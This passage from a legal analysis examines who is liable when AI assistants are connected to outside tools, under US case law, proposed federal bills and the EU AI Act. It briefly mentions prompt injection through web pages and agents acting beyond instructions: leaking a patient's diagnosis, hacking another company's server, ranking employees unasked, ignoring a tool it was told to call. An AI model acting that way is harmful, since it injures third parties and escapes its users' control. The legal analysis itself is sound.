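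If a component is sound and its seller did not substantially participate in integrating it into the finished product, the seller is not responsible for defects in that product. The injured person has to claim from the integrator, the company that combined the parts. The official comments to section 5 set a fairly high bar for participation. A supplier doesn't meet it merely by making a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice.

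Garcia used section 5 against Google. She alleged that Google's engineers had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud service and chips. Google denied all of this. A spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

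The judge held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character.AI had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged more, so her claim could proceed. The judge contrasted *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker Saturn. The court there found that this collaboration did not amount to substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars.

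The contrast is not entirely convincing. A seat maker that works with a car company's designers seems more involved in designing the car than a cloud provider is in designing a chatbot. Garcia's allegation about computing power shows that the app needed Google's service, not that Google helped to decide how the app would behave. If that were enough, almost every cloud host could share liability for its customers' products. Her allegations about the model and its inventors are stronger. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman describes how the technology began at Google, left with the founders and partly returned when Google licensed it and rehired key engineers. Few tool suppliers have a history like that with the products that call their tools.

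Suppose the vendor builds the drug-information service into the medication assistant. If a fault in the drug company's software multiplies doses by ten, the component is defective and the drug company is liable, assuming the court treats the service as a product. The vendor is liable too, as the seller of the finished assistant. If the service returns the right number in micrograms and the assistant displays it as milligrams, the drug company is liable only if it substantially participated in the integration.

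If the drug company only publishes a connector with documentation and answers the vendor's support questions, that looks like technical advice. It would be different if its engineers had helped write the instructions that determine when the assistant looks up a dose and how it presents the answer. The same test applies to the firm that trained the language model. Publishing an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol probably doesn't make anyone a component supplier, because the standard resembles the publicly available technology that the judge in *Garcia* considered insufficient.

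The assistant can also be the component. When the care home connects it to a cabinet that releases pills, the home creates a combination that the vendor did not design. Under section 5, the vendor would be liable if the assistant itself was defective or if the vendor had substantially participated in designing the combination. Substantial participation is harder to show than control under the EU directive, for which the manufacturer's consent to the connection is enough. Listing the cabinet in a catalogue might count as consent under the directive, but would hardly count as participating in the design under section 5.

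### When the customer alters the product

A manufacturer can also argue that its product was safe until somebody changed it. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, accepted a broad version of this defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the moving parts. The customer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous string, so it cut a hole in the gate to let the string through. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole, and the machine crushed it.

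The court held that a manufacturer is not liable, under either strict liability or negligence, for an injury caused by a later modification that substantially alters the product. It accepted that a manufacturer might foresee such abuse but placed responsibility on the employer that chose to cut the gate. Many of these claims are brought against manufacturers because American employees generally receive workers' compensation for injuries at work and so can't sue their employers.

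The vendor of the medication assistant could rely on *Robinson* if it had designed the assistant to wait for a nurse's confirmation and the care home had written its own software to get around that step, much as the customer in *Robinson* cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. But most connections are not like this. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court declined to apply *Robinson* automatically to a forklift whose maker had designed the overhead guard to be removable. A confirmation step that can be turned off in the assistant's settings is rather like that guard. And a customer who adds a tool through the vendor's own connector menu is using the product as the vendor designed it, which weakens any claim that the customer altered it.

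*Robinson* also assumes that the product has left the manufacturer's possession and control. A moulding machine does, but a cloud-based assistant stays on servers the vendor runs or rents. The vendor may be able to see which tools a customer has connected, and can often block one the same day. The EU directive extends the manufacturer's control to later updates, whereas an American court would have to decide whether a defence designed for machinery still fits. Courts in many other states are less generous to manufacturers and hold them liable for alterations they could reasonably have foreseen.

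Even in New York, the protection has a limit. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old grocery worker lost part of his arm after his hand was caught in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard, which someone later removed. Hobart knew that many of its customers removed the guards, and it began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962, a year after it sold this one. The Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when *Robinson* would defeat a design claim. It reasoned in part that a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof design, and that a manufacturer may learn of dangerous alterations after the sale.

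When the case returned to the federal appeals court in 1999, Hobart argued that it didn't need to warn of an obvious danger. The court answered that a worker may see that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that it should have a guard. The jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, before a further trial on the worker's own share. A manufacturer that has a duty to warn therefore doesn't necessarily bear most of the fault.

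*Liriano* fits connected tools better than *Robinson* does. If the vendor's records show that care homes are linking the assistant to pill cabinets, the vendor knows as much as Hobart did, and it can warn customers at almost no cost with a message on the connection screen. A care home would learn very little from a general notice that outside tools may be unsafe. A useful warning would explain that the assistant can misread prescriptions and that the vendor designed it for a nurse to check each dose. The warning also has to reach the nurse who hands out the pills, who may never see the connection screen if an administrator connects the cabinet.

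### Warnings about another company's part

In *Liriano* the danger came from the manufacturer's own grinder, but when an AI system is connected to a tool, the danger often comes from the tool. Courts disagree on whether a company must warn about a product it neither made nor sold. The leading cases concern asbestos on ships. Manufacturers sold pumps, turbines and valves to the US Navy, often without the asbestos insulation or parts that the equipment needed, and other companies supplied the asbestos. Sailors who breathed the dust later developed cancer.

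The US Supreme Court decided two such cases together in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The manufacturers argued that they never had to warn about a part somebody else added, and the sailors' families argued that a manufacturer should warn whenever it could foresee the dangerous combination. By six votes to three, the court took a middle position. A manufacturer has a duty to warn if three conditions are met:

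1. Its product requires the incorporation of the part.
2. It knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses.
3. It has no reason to believe that the product's users will realise this danger.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer directs customers to add it, if the manufacturer supplied a similar part that it knows will need replacing, or if the product would be useless without it. A medication assistant meets this condition if it has no drug data of its own and depends on a database to give any dose, but a general assistant that somebody chooses to connect to a drug database does not.

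The other two conditions suggest which dangers a vendor would have to mention. Asbestos was dangerous whoever supplied it, but most drug databases are safe and only one contains the error. The vendor has no reason to know of a hidden mistake in one supplier's figures, though it does have reason to know of dangers common to a whole class of tools. For example, an agent that needs web search to work can obey hostile instructions on a page it reads, and many users don't realise this. A warning about prompt injection therefore fits *DeVries* much better than a warning about one bad database.

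*DeVries* was decided under maritime law, which federal courts make and which traditionally gives sailors special protection. It does not bind state courts in ordinary product cases. The California Supreme Court had earlier taken a narrower view of manufacturers' liability in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the family of a sailor who died of an asbestos-related cancer sued companies that had made valves and pumps for his ship. The court held that foreseeing that its product will be used with another company's does not make a manufacturer liable for harm from the other product. The manufacturer is liable only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use.

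New York's highest court reached nearly the opposite result in 2016, in another claim against Crane that was part of the New York City asbestos litigation. It held that a manufacturer must warn of a known danger from combining its product with another company's if its own product needs the other to work as intended, whether for reasons of design, mechanics or economic necessity. The table applies the three rules to a vendor that did not supply the drug database.

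| Rule | Assistant that cannot give doses without a drug database | General assistant that a user connects to one |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime law (*DeVries*) | Must warn of a likely danger that it has reason to know of and users would not realise | Probably no duty, because it doesn't require the database |
| New York (2016) | Must warn of a known danger from the combination | Probably no duty, because it works as intended without the database |
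| California (*O'Neil*) | Liable only if the assistant contributed substantially to the harm or the vendor helped create the harmful combination | The same test |

*O'Neil* may protect AI vendors less than it appears to, although it looks like the best rule for them. In *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld* (2004), makers of power tools faced liability for toxic dust from other companies' grinding discs and metals. The *O'Neil* court distinguished that case because the spinning tools created the dust, while the valves in *O'Neil* did not release the asbestos themselves. An assistant that turns a wrong number into an instruction to swallow ten tablets resembles the power tool more than the valve. A claimant in California could therefore argue that the assistant itself contributed substantially to the harm.

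### Whether makers should pay for foreseeable combinations

The argument for protecting makers of general-purpose components is mainly that they know less about the finished product than the integrator does. A search company may serve thousands of products and can't study the design of each one. If it were liable whenever an integrator combined its service with something dangerous, it would have to supervise designs that the integrator understands better, and the integrator would have less reason to be careful. The integrator chooses the product's purpose, can test the combination and can refuse to sell it.

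There is also a risk that suppliers will withdraw. Another company designed jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. When the implants failed, patients also sued DuPont, which won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales of materials to implant makers, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to shield suppliers. This episode is the best evidence on the component makers' side, because it shows that legal costs alone can drive away a supplier whose product was sound. A search service that earns a fraction of a cent per query might similarly restrict sales to makers of medical assistants.

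The argument for holding AI companies liable is that they often know more than DuPont did. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a model product liability bill for US states, points out that the leading developers have practically exclusive access to the training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. A business that builds on the model can't examine any of these. The institute also criticises developers' contracts that shift liability to such businesses. Some vendors can see dangerous combinations appear in their own records. They can also change every copy of the product at once, which DuPont couldn't do with Teflon already implanted in patients' jaws.

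The weakness of this argument is that foreseeability excludes very little. A company that sells an assistant with an open connection can foresee that somebody will attach almost anything to it, from a calendar to a pill cabinet. If foreseeability were enough, makers would be liable for nearly every combination, which is why the court in *O'Neil* refused to rely on it alone. The case for liability is much stronger if the maker knew of a specific danger and could easily have prevented it by blocking a connection, adding a check or displaying a warning. A model developer or assistant vendor will often be in that position, but a small tool supplier that sees only isolated queries usually will not.

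The model bill goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a leading developer counts as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". This would reverse the result in *Robinson*, because the developer would remain responsible after a customer's foreseeable alteration. If the developer trained the model to call tools, connecting an ordinary tool to it seems foreseeable. But the bill divides the final cost among developers, distributors and deployers according to what each contributed to the harm.

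### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could replace some of these rules. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. It would end the argument in *Garcia* over whether such a system is a product or a service. It would also cover financial and reputational injury, so someone could sue if an agent sent money to the wrong account. Neither the EU directive nor ordinary American product liability normally covers purely financial losses.

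The bill makes the developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer, which is anyone who uses or operates the system, is liable as if it were the developer if it makes a "substantial modification". The change has to meet all of these conditions:

- The deployer made it deliberately.
- The developer had not authorised it or reasonably anticipated it when the product left the developer's control.
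- It alters the system's purpose, use, function, design or manner of use from what the developer originally designed, tested or intended.
- It does more than reduce or mitigate a risk.

The pill cabinet probably meets this definition if the vendor sold the assistant only for written reminders and offered no way to control equipment. If the vendor advertised connections to medical devices, it had at least anticipated the change, so the care home would not become liable as a developer. A tool that only warned of dangerous drug combinations would not count because it would only reduce a risk, but even an improvement can count under the EU AI Act's test for high-risk systems.

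"Reasonably anticipated" is an objective test. A court would ask what the vendor should have expected, so a vendor with an open connection could not avoid responsibility by leaving connectors out of its tests, as it might try to do under the AI Act. The more openly a vendor invites customers to attach tools, the fewer of those tools would count as substantial modifications. The definition covers only deliberate changes by a deployer. If the drug company rewrites its service after the care home connects it, the care home has not deliberately changed anything. The same difficulty arises when an agent enables a tool by itself.

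A deployer's substantial modification doesn't release the developer completely. The developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification, and the exception doesn't extend to claims for careless design or missing warnings. Suppose the assistant misreads a prescription and the cabinet releases the wrong pills because the home has removed the nurse's check. Both companies contributed, so both could be liable. The wording on how they share the cost is awkward because it makes them "jointly and severally" liable, which normally means each owes the full amount, yet limits each company's liability to the portion of harm it caused.

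The bill also protects deployers that only use a product. A court would have to dismiss the care home from the case if the home had neither modified nor misused the assistant, and the vendor was before the court and able to pay. If the vendor was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the injured resident could claim from the care home instead, and the home could try to recover the money from the vendor. A care home that buys a cheap assistant from an obscure foreign company would therefore take on a risk it could largely avoid by choosing an established vendor.

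The bill has no separate category for tool suppliers, but many would count as developers. It defines an AI system as software that makes or facilitates predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods". A drug service that calculates a dose from a patient's weight easily fits this definition. A simple database search might too, in which case its supplier would be liable for defects in the search tool under the same law as the assistant's vendor.

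The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in late September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, and the committee does not appear to have approved it by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The law firm also cites President Trump's December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy as a complication. An executive order cannot by itself abolish state product liability law, and the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

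### The SAFE AI Act draft and other proposals

The most recent proposal is mainly a safety law with a liability rule attached. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. The act would require the most advanced developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The representatives released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

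Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A model would usually act against anyone outside the conversation through a connected tool. For example, an agent with a mail tool might send a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, or an agent on a security test might break into another company's server. The agent would not have been instructed to do either, and the victim would have no contract with the developer.

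Such a rule would simplify these claims, because the victim would not have to prove that the AI system was a product or that its design was defective. Much would depend on whose intention counts. If the user tells an agent to delete old files and a badly described tool deletes a client's records instead, neither the user nor the developer intended the result, yet the tool supplier caused the mistake. Holding the model's developer liable would give the client a solvent company to sue, but that company may never have seen the tool. The rule would be less unfair if the developer could then recover from the supplier.

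Other members of Congress want similar changes. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to bring claims against AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

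The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, which its sponsors have published for comment. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, according to Transformer. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so state courts would probably still decide most injury claims involving connected tools even if Congress passed it.

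## How much a connected tool changes a system, and who could have foreseen it

When a care home connects its medication assistant to a pill cabinet, responsibility may stay with the vendor, pass to the home or fall on both. Under most of the laws discussed so far, this depends on how much the tool changed the assistant and whether the vendor foresaw the connection or should have. Researchers have partly measured how much tools change a system. Foresight is harder to establish, because an agent can take on a new kind of task, or a connected system can change, without anyone deciding it should.

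### The same model with and without tools

*Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six commercial models on the same knowledge, reasoning and programming tasks, with and without tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. With tools, eight of the nine scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 changed by five percentage points or less, and some of them fell. The ninth, a programming score, rose from 39% to 65%.

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested models that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Adding tools made most of them more accurate and reduced the steps they needed. Accuracy could improve even on tasks where none of the tools was useful, which the paper attributes to the available tools helping the model rule out wrong approaches. If that is right, a tool can affect a system that never calls it, because the tool's description is part of the model's input.

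A connected tool can also go unused. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave a coding agent a tool that maps how the files in a program depend on each other, and instructed the agent to call it before editing anything. The agent never called it in 51 of 88 trials. It scored 99.5% on average when it used the tool and 80.2% when it didn't. The tool probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the agent chose when to use it. It ignored the tool in all 30 trials on one type of task, so the two averages cover different mixtures of tasks.

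The software around the model matters as well. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran five models in seven agent products on a single programming task. It compared tools connected through the Model Context Protocol with ordinary typed commands, measuring how much text the model had to read. With the protocol attached, that amount was 16 times higher in OpenAI's Codex but 43% lower in Claude Code. In the thirteen cases where the same product ran the same model both ways, the ratio of the two amounts ranged from 0.43 to 29.06, with a median of 0.93. The paper concludes that the results are too scattered to show an effect in either direction.

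A system can behave differently in a new place even when its model, tools and software stay the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the models and the oversight tools, the agent did much better in the company's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

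### Faults in public tool servers

A tool can also change a system by going wrong. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a large study of faults that developers met in practice, sorted them into five categories. The most common faults concerned the server's settings, the configuration of its tools and the configuration between the server and the host application. Many problems thus come from connecting two pieces of software, even if each works properly alone. In a lawsuit, such a fault would suggest that whoever set up the connection was responsible, which could be the vendor, the tool supplier or the customer.

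*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that most public servers are small, with less than 50 megabytes of files and under 100,000 lines of code. A vendor could realistically review a server of that size before approving it. A minority are very large and rely heavily on code from other developers, which makes hidden flaws more likely. Flaws in abandoned projects may go unfixed. A server may also change while its name stays the same, which *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) calls silent drift.

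### What such results can show about legal risk

Comparing a system's benchmark scores with and without a tool can provide good evidence that the tool affects accuracy, which is one of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But a benchmark score is an average over tasks that the researchers chose, and the legal tests also concern purpose, human oversight and new hazards. A mail tool might let a recruitment assistant reject people without a recruiter's review, even if every score stays the same. A tool that nearly doubles an ordinary coding assistant's score may have no legal consequence.

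The numbers also become outdated quickly. Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and most of the others in these tests, and they may choose and use tools quite differently. Counts of server faults show which mistakes are common, but not how many people each one harmed or how likely a particular assistant is to cause an injury.

A tool's effect also depends on the other tools already connected. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of thumb adopted by the Spanish data protection authority in February 2026, under which an agent without human oversight shouldn't combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. Suppose a recruitment assistant already reads CVs from strangers and has access to personnel files. Adding a mail tool completes the combination, although the same tool would be fairly harmless in an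 assistant that only handles the canteen menu. A study that tests one tool at a time would miss this interaction.

A vendor or employer would learn more from a comparison designed around the legal requirement. For example, it could have the recruitment assistant rank the same thousand fictional applicants with and without web search, then check how many rankings changed, whether older applicants lost more places than younger ones, and whether recruiters still noticed the errors.

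### An agent that enters a high-risk use by itself

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is foreseen if the provider planned for it in its assessment. In many American cases on altered products, the test is whether the manufacturer should have expected the change. Neither approach was designed for a system that extends its own use.

In an example from CERRE, a vendor sells a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk, and later adds planning and the use of external tools so that the assistant can act with much less supervision. A company connects the assistant to its internal systems, and the assistant begins to do things that contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that.

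The example doesn't specify what the agent does, but a manager might ask it to find five people for a new project. The agent could then search the personnel database, read performance reviews, rank forty employees and invite the top five. The Act lists allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal traits as a high-risk use, so a product built for this purpose would probably be high-risk.

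Article 25(1)(c) makes someone the provider if they change an ordinary system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. None of the candidates fits well:

- The vendor added the ability to use tools, but it specified no purpose connected with employment.
- The company gave the agent access to personnel records, perhaps only so that staff could ask how much holiday they had left.
- The manager asked for five names and didn't tell the agent to rank anyone by their reviews.

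The agent chose the method, but it isn't a person and can't be a provider. CERRE concludes that the provision is poorly suited to systems whose real purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

Declared purpose can be a difficult test to apply even without an autonomous agent. In another of CERRE's examples, university teachers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand against those solutions. The assistant doesn't grade anyone, but a mistake in a sample solution could lower a student's marks. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them as high-risk or not. Vendors will therefore struggle to predict whether uses that nobody has described to them are high-risk.

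The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would rely less on what the provider declares. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Nannini and colleagues argue that a general statement excluding high-risk use is not enough if the way the product calls tools makes such use easy. They recommend technical restrictions as well as contractual ones.

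This would give the staffing example a clearer answer. A vendor that advertises that its agent can work with all of a company's records can foresee that someone will use it to compare employees, so it would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. But many general-purpose agents would also become high-risk because of what a few customers might do with them. Technical restrictions would help only partly. The vendor can refuse to connect recruitment software, but it can't easily stop an agent from reading a spreadsheet that lists employees and their sales figures.

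### One update and four hospital systems

In the staffing example, an agent went beyond its expected use. CERRE also describes a hospital where a problem may arise even though every system stays within its purpose. The hospital bought four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. Each vendor assessed its own product, and the hospital's information system passes results from one AI system to the next.

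| System | What it does | What it receives from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | The risk rating from A |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient's condition worsens | The risk class from A, which determines how sensitive its alarm is |
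| D | Helps to allocate beds and decide on discharge | The probability of deterioration from C |

The provider of A then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so the recalibration is probably not a substantial modification.

The update can still cause problems in the downstream tools. Suppose the old version overestimated the risk for healthy people over 75, and the new one moves such a patient from the high-risk class to a lower one. Her new rating is more accurate, but C's maker set its alarm levels using patients the old version had classified. C now applies a less sensitive alarm to her and may warn the nurses later than it would have before the update. B may also receive ratings outside the range its maker tested. If C's estimates become less reliable,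 D's suggestions about discharge will probably get worse too.

A improved, though nobody altered B, C or D. The definition of a substantial modification refers to a change to an AI system, and it is hard to find such a change in C, where the code, settings and purpose are unchanged. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification would treat some combinations of AI systems as a single system, but that wouldn't determine which company has to reassess the combination.

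Several parties could have foreseen part of the problem. The maker of C designed its alarm to depend on another company's risk class and must have known that company would eventually update its model. The provider of A knew about the update but perhaps not about C. The hospital knew it had connected A and C but may not have had the data to test them together. The maker of C therefore seems best placed to prevent the problem if it designed its product specifically for use with A. If the hospital chose A from several possible sources, it has a stronger duty to find out about updates.

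The Act offers some help. Because A's output is an input to C, the makers arguably need a written agreement under Article 25(4), which could require notice before A changes its risk classes. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their products after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that one company should have primary responsibility before a product is sold, but afterwards every company in the chain should share the information others need to prevent and resolve incidents. In the hospital, A's provider could supply both the old and new risk classes for a month while the makers of B and C retest their products.

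The hospital's problem can also occur on a smaller scale inside a single product. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that delegates work to three others, which find information, write code and draft email. Whether this is one AI system or four depends on whether a vendor sells the smaller agents separately or uses them only as internal parts. If it is one system, its provider has to assess the chain as a whole. If the vendor buys the email agent from another company, an update to that agent can cause the problem.

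### Behaviour that changes without a trace

Nannini and colleagues are stricter than CERRE. They argue that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, and so cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market.

Their argument starts from three kinds of change. An agent that chooses among the tools in a documented catalogue is behaving as expected, provided the vendor tested and documented this behaviour in the conformity assessment. An agent that keeps training on its users' data may be undergoing a substantial modification if the vendor didn't plan for this training. The hardest case is an agent that gradually finds new ways to use its tools, accumulates memories that alter its decisions, or combines permitted tools to do something nobody considered.

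An agent's answers vary from one run to the next even when nothing has changed. To distinguish this variation from real drift, the vendor needs a record of which tools, memories and rules the agent had at each point. Without it, the vendor can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, and so can't show that the agent remains accurate and robust, that people can oversee it effectively, or that its logs are adequate.

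The reasoning is convincing for agents that leave no trace, but the conclusion would not apply to a high-risk agent with a fixed list of tools, no lasting memory and good logs. Nannini and colleagues also wrote in April 2026, before the July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so the obstacle they describe is now a future one.

Nannini and colleagues propose that the vendor save a dated copy of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and rules at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and investigate when the difference exceeds a set limit. A written procedure would determine whether the change was a substantial modification. They admit that no mature methods for measuring such drift in multi-agent systems have yet been published, so vendors would have to develop some of the measurements themselves.

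If a supplier changed a tool without changing its description, saved copies would not reveal the change. To detect it, the vendor would have to test the tool itself, for example by sending the same twenty queries every night and comparing the answers.

### An inventory of actions and connections

Nannini and colleagues want the vendor to start with an exhaustive inventory of the external actions the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. They consider this more useful than classifying the agent by its technical design, because agents with the same design can be subject to very different legal requirements. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs little more than a notice that it is AI, while one that screens CVs is high-risk.

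For each tool, the vendor would check whether it processes personal data, works with a connected device, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each positive answer leads to another EU law. For instance, a mail tool in the recruitment assistant processes personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies whatever the AI Act requires. The mail tool also affects applicants who have never used the assistant and may not know it exists.

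An inventory would help settle disputes about what a vendor foresaw. If the vendor of the medication assistant had listed pill cabinets as a likely connection and described the danger, it couldn't easily claim later that it hadn't foreseen the care home's cabinet. Some vendors might therefore prefer a shorter list, but leaving out a likely connection would look careless wherever the law considers what a vendor should have foreseen.

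The inventory can't be complete if the agent finds tools while it is running. Nannini and colleagues point out that the original assessment then covers a list of tools that may already be out of date. The vendor can foresee that its agent will use some payment service, but not which one or how well it works.

### How broad a declaration in advance can be

Adding a tool can count as a planned change under the AI Act if the provider both determined and assessed the change in advance, which takes more than mentioning the tool in its documents. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes such a change as leaving the system the same, while a substantial modification creates a new one.

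*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows how this might work for an agent that helps assess credit. Only the software around the model may change. Each change has a version number, must pass a measured test before the system adopts it, and leaves a record for an examiner. The paper links the design to the exception for learning systems in Article 43(4), but presents it only as a candidate answer that no US regulator has endorsed. The same records would help a provider show that it had planned to add a tool.

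How much a declaration assesses depends on its wording. The table compares four that the vendor of the recruitment assistant might write.

| Declared tools | What the vendor can test beforehand | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One named calendar, in a fixed version | The exact combination | Little, until the supplier changes it |
| Read-only connections to the employer's own personnel records | The assistant with simulated records that are wrong, missing or hostile | The quality of each employer's records |
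| Any tool for human resources work | A few examples | Whether the next tool reads data, sends messages or makes decisions |
| Any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol | A few examples | Almost everything that matters |

The second declaration is broad but still useful. The vendor doesn't need to see every personnel database, because it knows the worst a read-only connection can do is supply bad or hostile data, and it can simulate that. The third is less specific than it sounds, because "human resources" is only a subject, and a tool in that field might display a holiday calendar or dismiss an employee. A vendor that can't describe the worst result a permitted tool could cause has not assessed anything by making the declaration.

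Even a well-defined class of tools needs a limit on how many can be connected. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested how often three models picked the right tool as the number of available tools grew. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 98.4% of the time with 10 tools but about 88% of the time with 100, and the other two declined by similar amounts. These were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. But a provider that tests its assistant with ten harmless connectors hasn't shown that it will work as well with a hundred.

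Nannini and colleagues note that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* different paths. That is 625 paths with 5 tools and 4 steps, and 64 million with 20 tools and 6 steps. They conclude that nobody can test such an agent exhaustively before sale. That is true, but nobody tests ordinary software on every possible path either. A vendor can concentrate on the dangerous paths, such as those that end with a payment or a message to an outsider, and make the software stop for approval before that last step.

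The limits also have to be enforced technically. Nannini and colleagues stress that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. If an agent only summarises email, its connection should not allow it to send or delete messages. Similarly, the recruitment vendor's declaration would be worth little unless the software blocked connections that could write to the personnel records.

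Tools that an agent finds for itself can meet this standard if they come from a closed catalogue whose entries all satisfy the declared limits. They can't meet it if the agent may use any service on the open web, because the provider hasn't described a class of tools.

### What the customer has to do

A declaration also depends on customers staying within it. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that these customers, as deployers, have light duties even though they have perhaps the most control over an agent in use. Deployers often decide which tools an agent can use, what permissions it has and where it works. But as Gardhouse and colleagues read the AI Act, the only duties of a deployer that help ensure a high-risk system performs well are to monitor it and keep its logs. New tools can also create serious risks that have little to do with the system's declared purpose, and in that case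 no stricter duties follow.

Gardhouse and colleagues see the same imbalance in human oversight. A provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must assign competent people and follow the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't clearly require it to set up complex oversight mechanisms. In one passage they even state that deployers need not implement the specified measures at all.

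That stronger claim is doubtful. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate steps to follow those instructions. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, an employer that switches off the approval can hardly claim to be following them. When deployers connect their own databases, their duties over input data also matter for performance.

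The criticism is stronger where the instructions are vague. If the vendor requires only "appropriate human oversight", an employer could connect a mail tool, ask one trained employee to check the logs on Fridays, and argue that it has complied. The assistant may have rejected several hundred people before that check, and the employer cannot recall the letters. A vendor that wants its assessment to remain valid should therefore specify which actions need approval, who may give it, and which connections, if any, remove the need for it.

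## One emergency-dispatch assistant under every set of rules

In this invented case, a vendor sells an assistant that follows emergency calls, ranks them by urgency and proposes which ambulance to send. The assistant uses a language model to interpret the calls and another company's mapping tool to estimate travel times. Its two buyers are a European city and a US federal agency that operates ambulances in a national park.

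One evening in March 2028, a caller reports that a woman has collapsed. The assistant correctly ranks the call as urgent. But that morning the mapping company released an update that showed a closed bridge as open. The assistant estimates that an ambulance across the river can arrive in 6 minutes, and proposes it instead of one on the patient's side that would need 9. The dispatcher accepts, the ambulance has to turn back at the bridge and arrives after 21 minutes, and the patient dies. In this example, the ambulance on her side would probably have saved her, and the same thing happens to both buyers.

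This example also assumes that both buyers received the assistant in January 2028 and that the US rules are still those of December 2026. The delivery date matters under the European Union's amended AI Act, whose high-risk duties will apply by then, but an unchanged assistant that the vendor had marketed before December 2027 would still be exempt.

### Why the assistant is high-risk and the map probably is not

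The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a nearly identical product among their high-risk examples, a system for emergency centres that classifies calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency and routes responders. The assistant is still high-risk even though the dispatcher makes the final decision, since another high-risk example only alerts staff to life-threatening calls waiting in a queue and leaves the decision to them. But software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk.

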